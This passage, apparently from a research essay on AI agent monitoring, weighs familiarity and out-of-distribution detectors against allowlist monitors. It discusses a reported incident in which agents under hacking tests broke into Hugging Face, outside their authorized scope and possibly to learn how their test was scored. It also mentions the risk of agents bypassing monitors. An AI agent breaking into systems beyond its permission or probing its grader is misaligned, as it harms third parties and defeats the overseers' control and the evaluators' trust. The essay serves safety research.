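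Developers could avoid the problem of wording by asking a multiple-choice question about the plan. Agnihotri and Kapoor do something similar for mathematics by dividing a solution into steps and asking their grader which step contains the first error. The grader scored 0.772 on a standard test of this skill, compared with 0.722 for a model built specifically to grade steps. This shows that asking a short question can produce useful probabilities about a long text. However, a harmful step in a plan may look correct, unlike an algebra mistake, which is visible on the page.

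An agent could answer "how similar is this plan to ones you have carried out before?" in the same way, but no test published in 2026 seems to have checked language-model agents' ratings of how familiar a task or plan is. The instructions for quitting concerned risk and missing information, which overlap only partly with familiarity. Familiarity ratings would be hard to check because outside researchers rarely know what a model was trained on. A model trained on much of the internet will also have been trained on descriptions of nearly every kind of plan, including many that it has never carried out and that no grader has scored.

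### Agents outside their authorized scope

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. The published reports on this incident are strong evidence that agents can form and carry out plans their evaluators did not foresee.

The agents may have been trying to find out how the test was scored. If so, the incident also somewhat supports the worry about agents that aim at a grade, since such an agent would look for information about the grader. But this is a single incident, and the agents' motives are harder to establish than their actions.

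The incident is much weaker evidence about out-of-distribution detection, because a plan can be unauthorized without being unfamiliar. An employee who reads a colleague's mail may use the same program and clicks as for their own. A plan can also be unfamiliar but fully authorized, as when a chemist invents a new kind of solar cell in the company's laboratory. The agents at OpenAI were taking a hacking test, so many of their individual steps may well have resembled things they had practised. Their choice of target may or may not have been new to them.

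The published findings about the incident don't appear to include a measurement of how far the agents' plans were from their training data. There is also no sign that a familiarity detector was running, so the incident is not a case of one failing. OpenAI could run a detector on the agents' records and on records of ordinary tests, and check whether the distance from the training data rose before the attack began and how often it rose as much when nothing was wrong.

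A list of the computers that an agent may contact addresses the authorization problem more directly, because a monitor can check each connection against the list without judging whether the plan is new. However, an agent might still do harm on a computer it is allowed to use, and someone has to make sure that the agent can't bypass the monitor.
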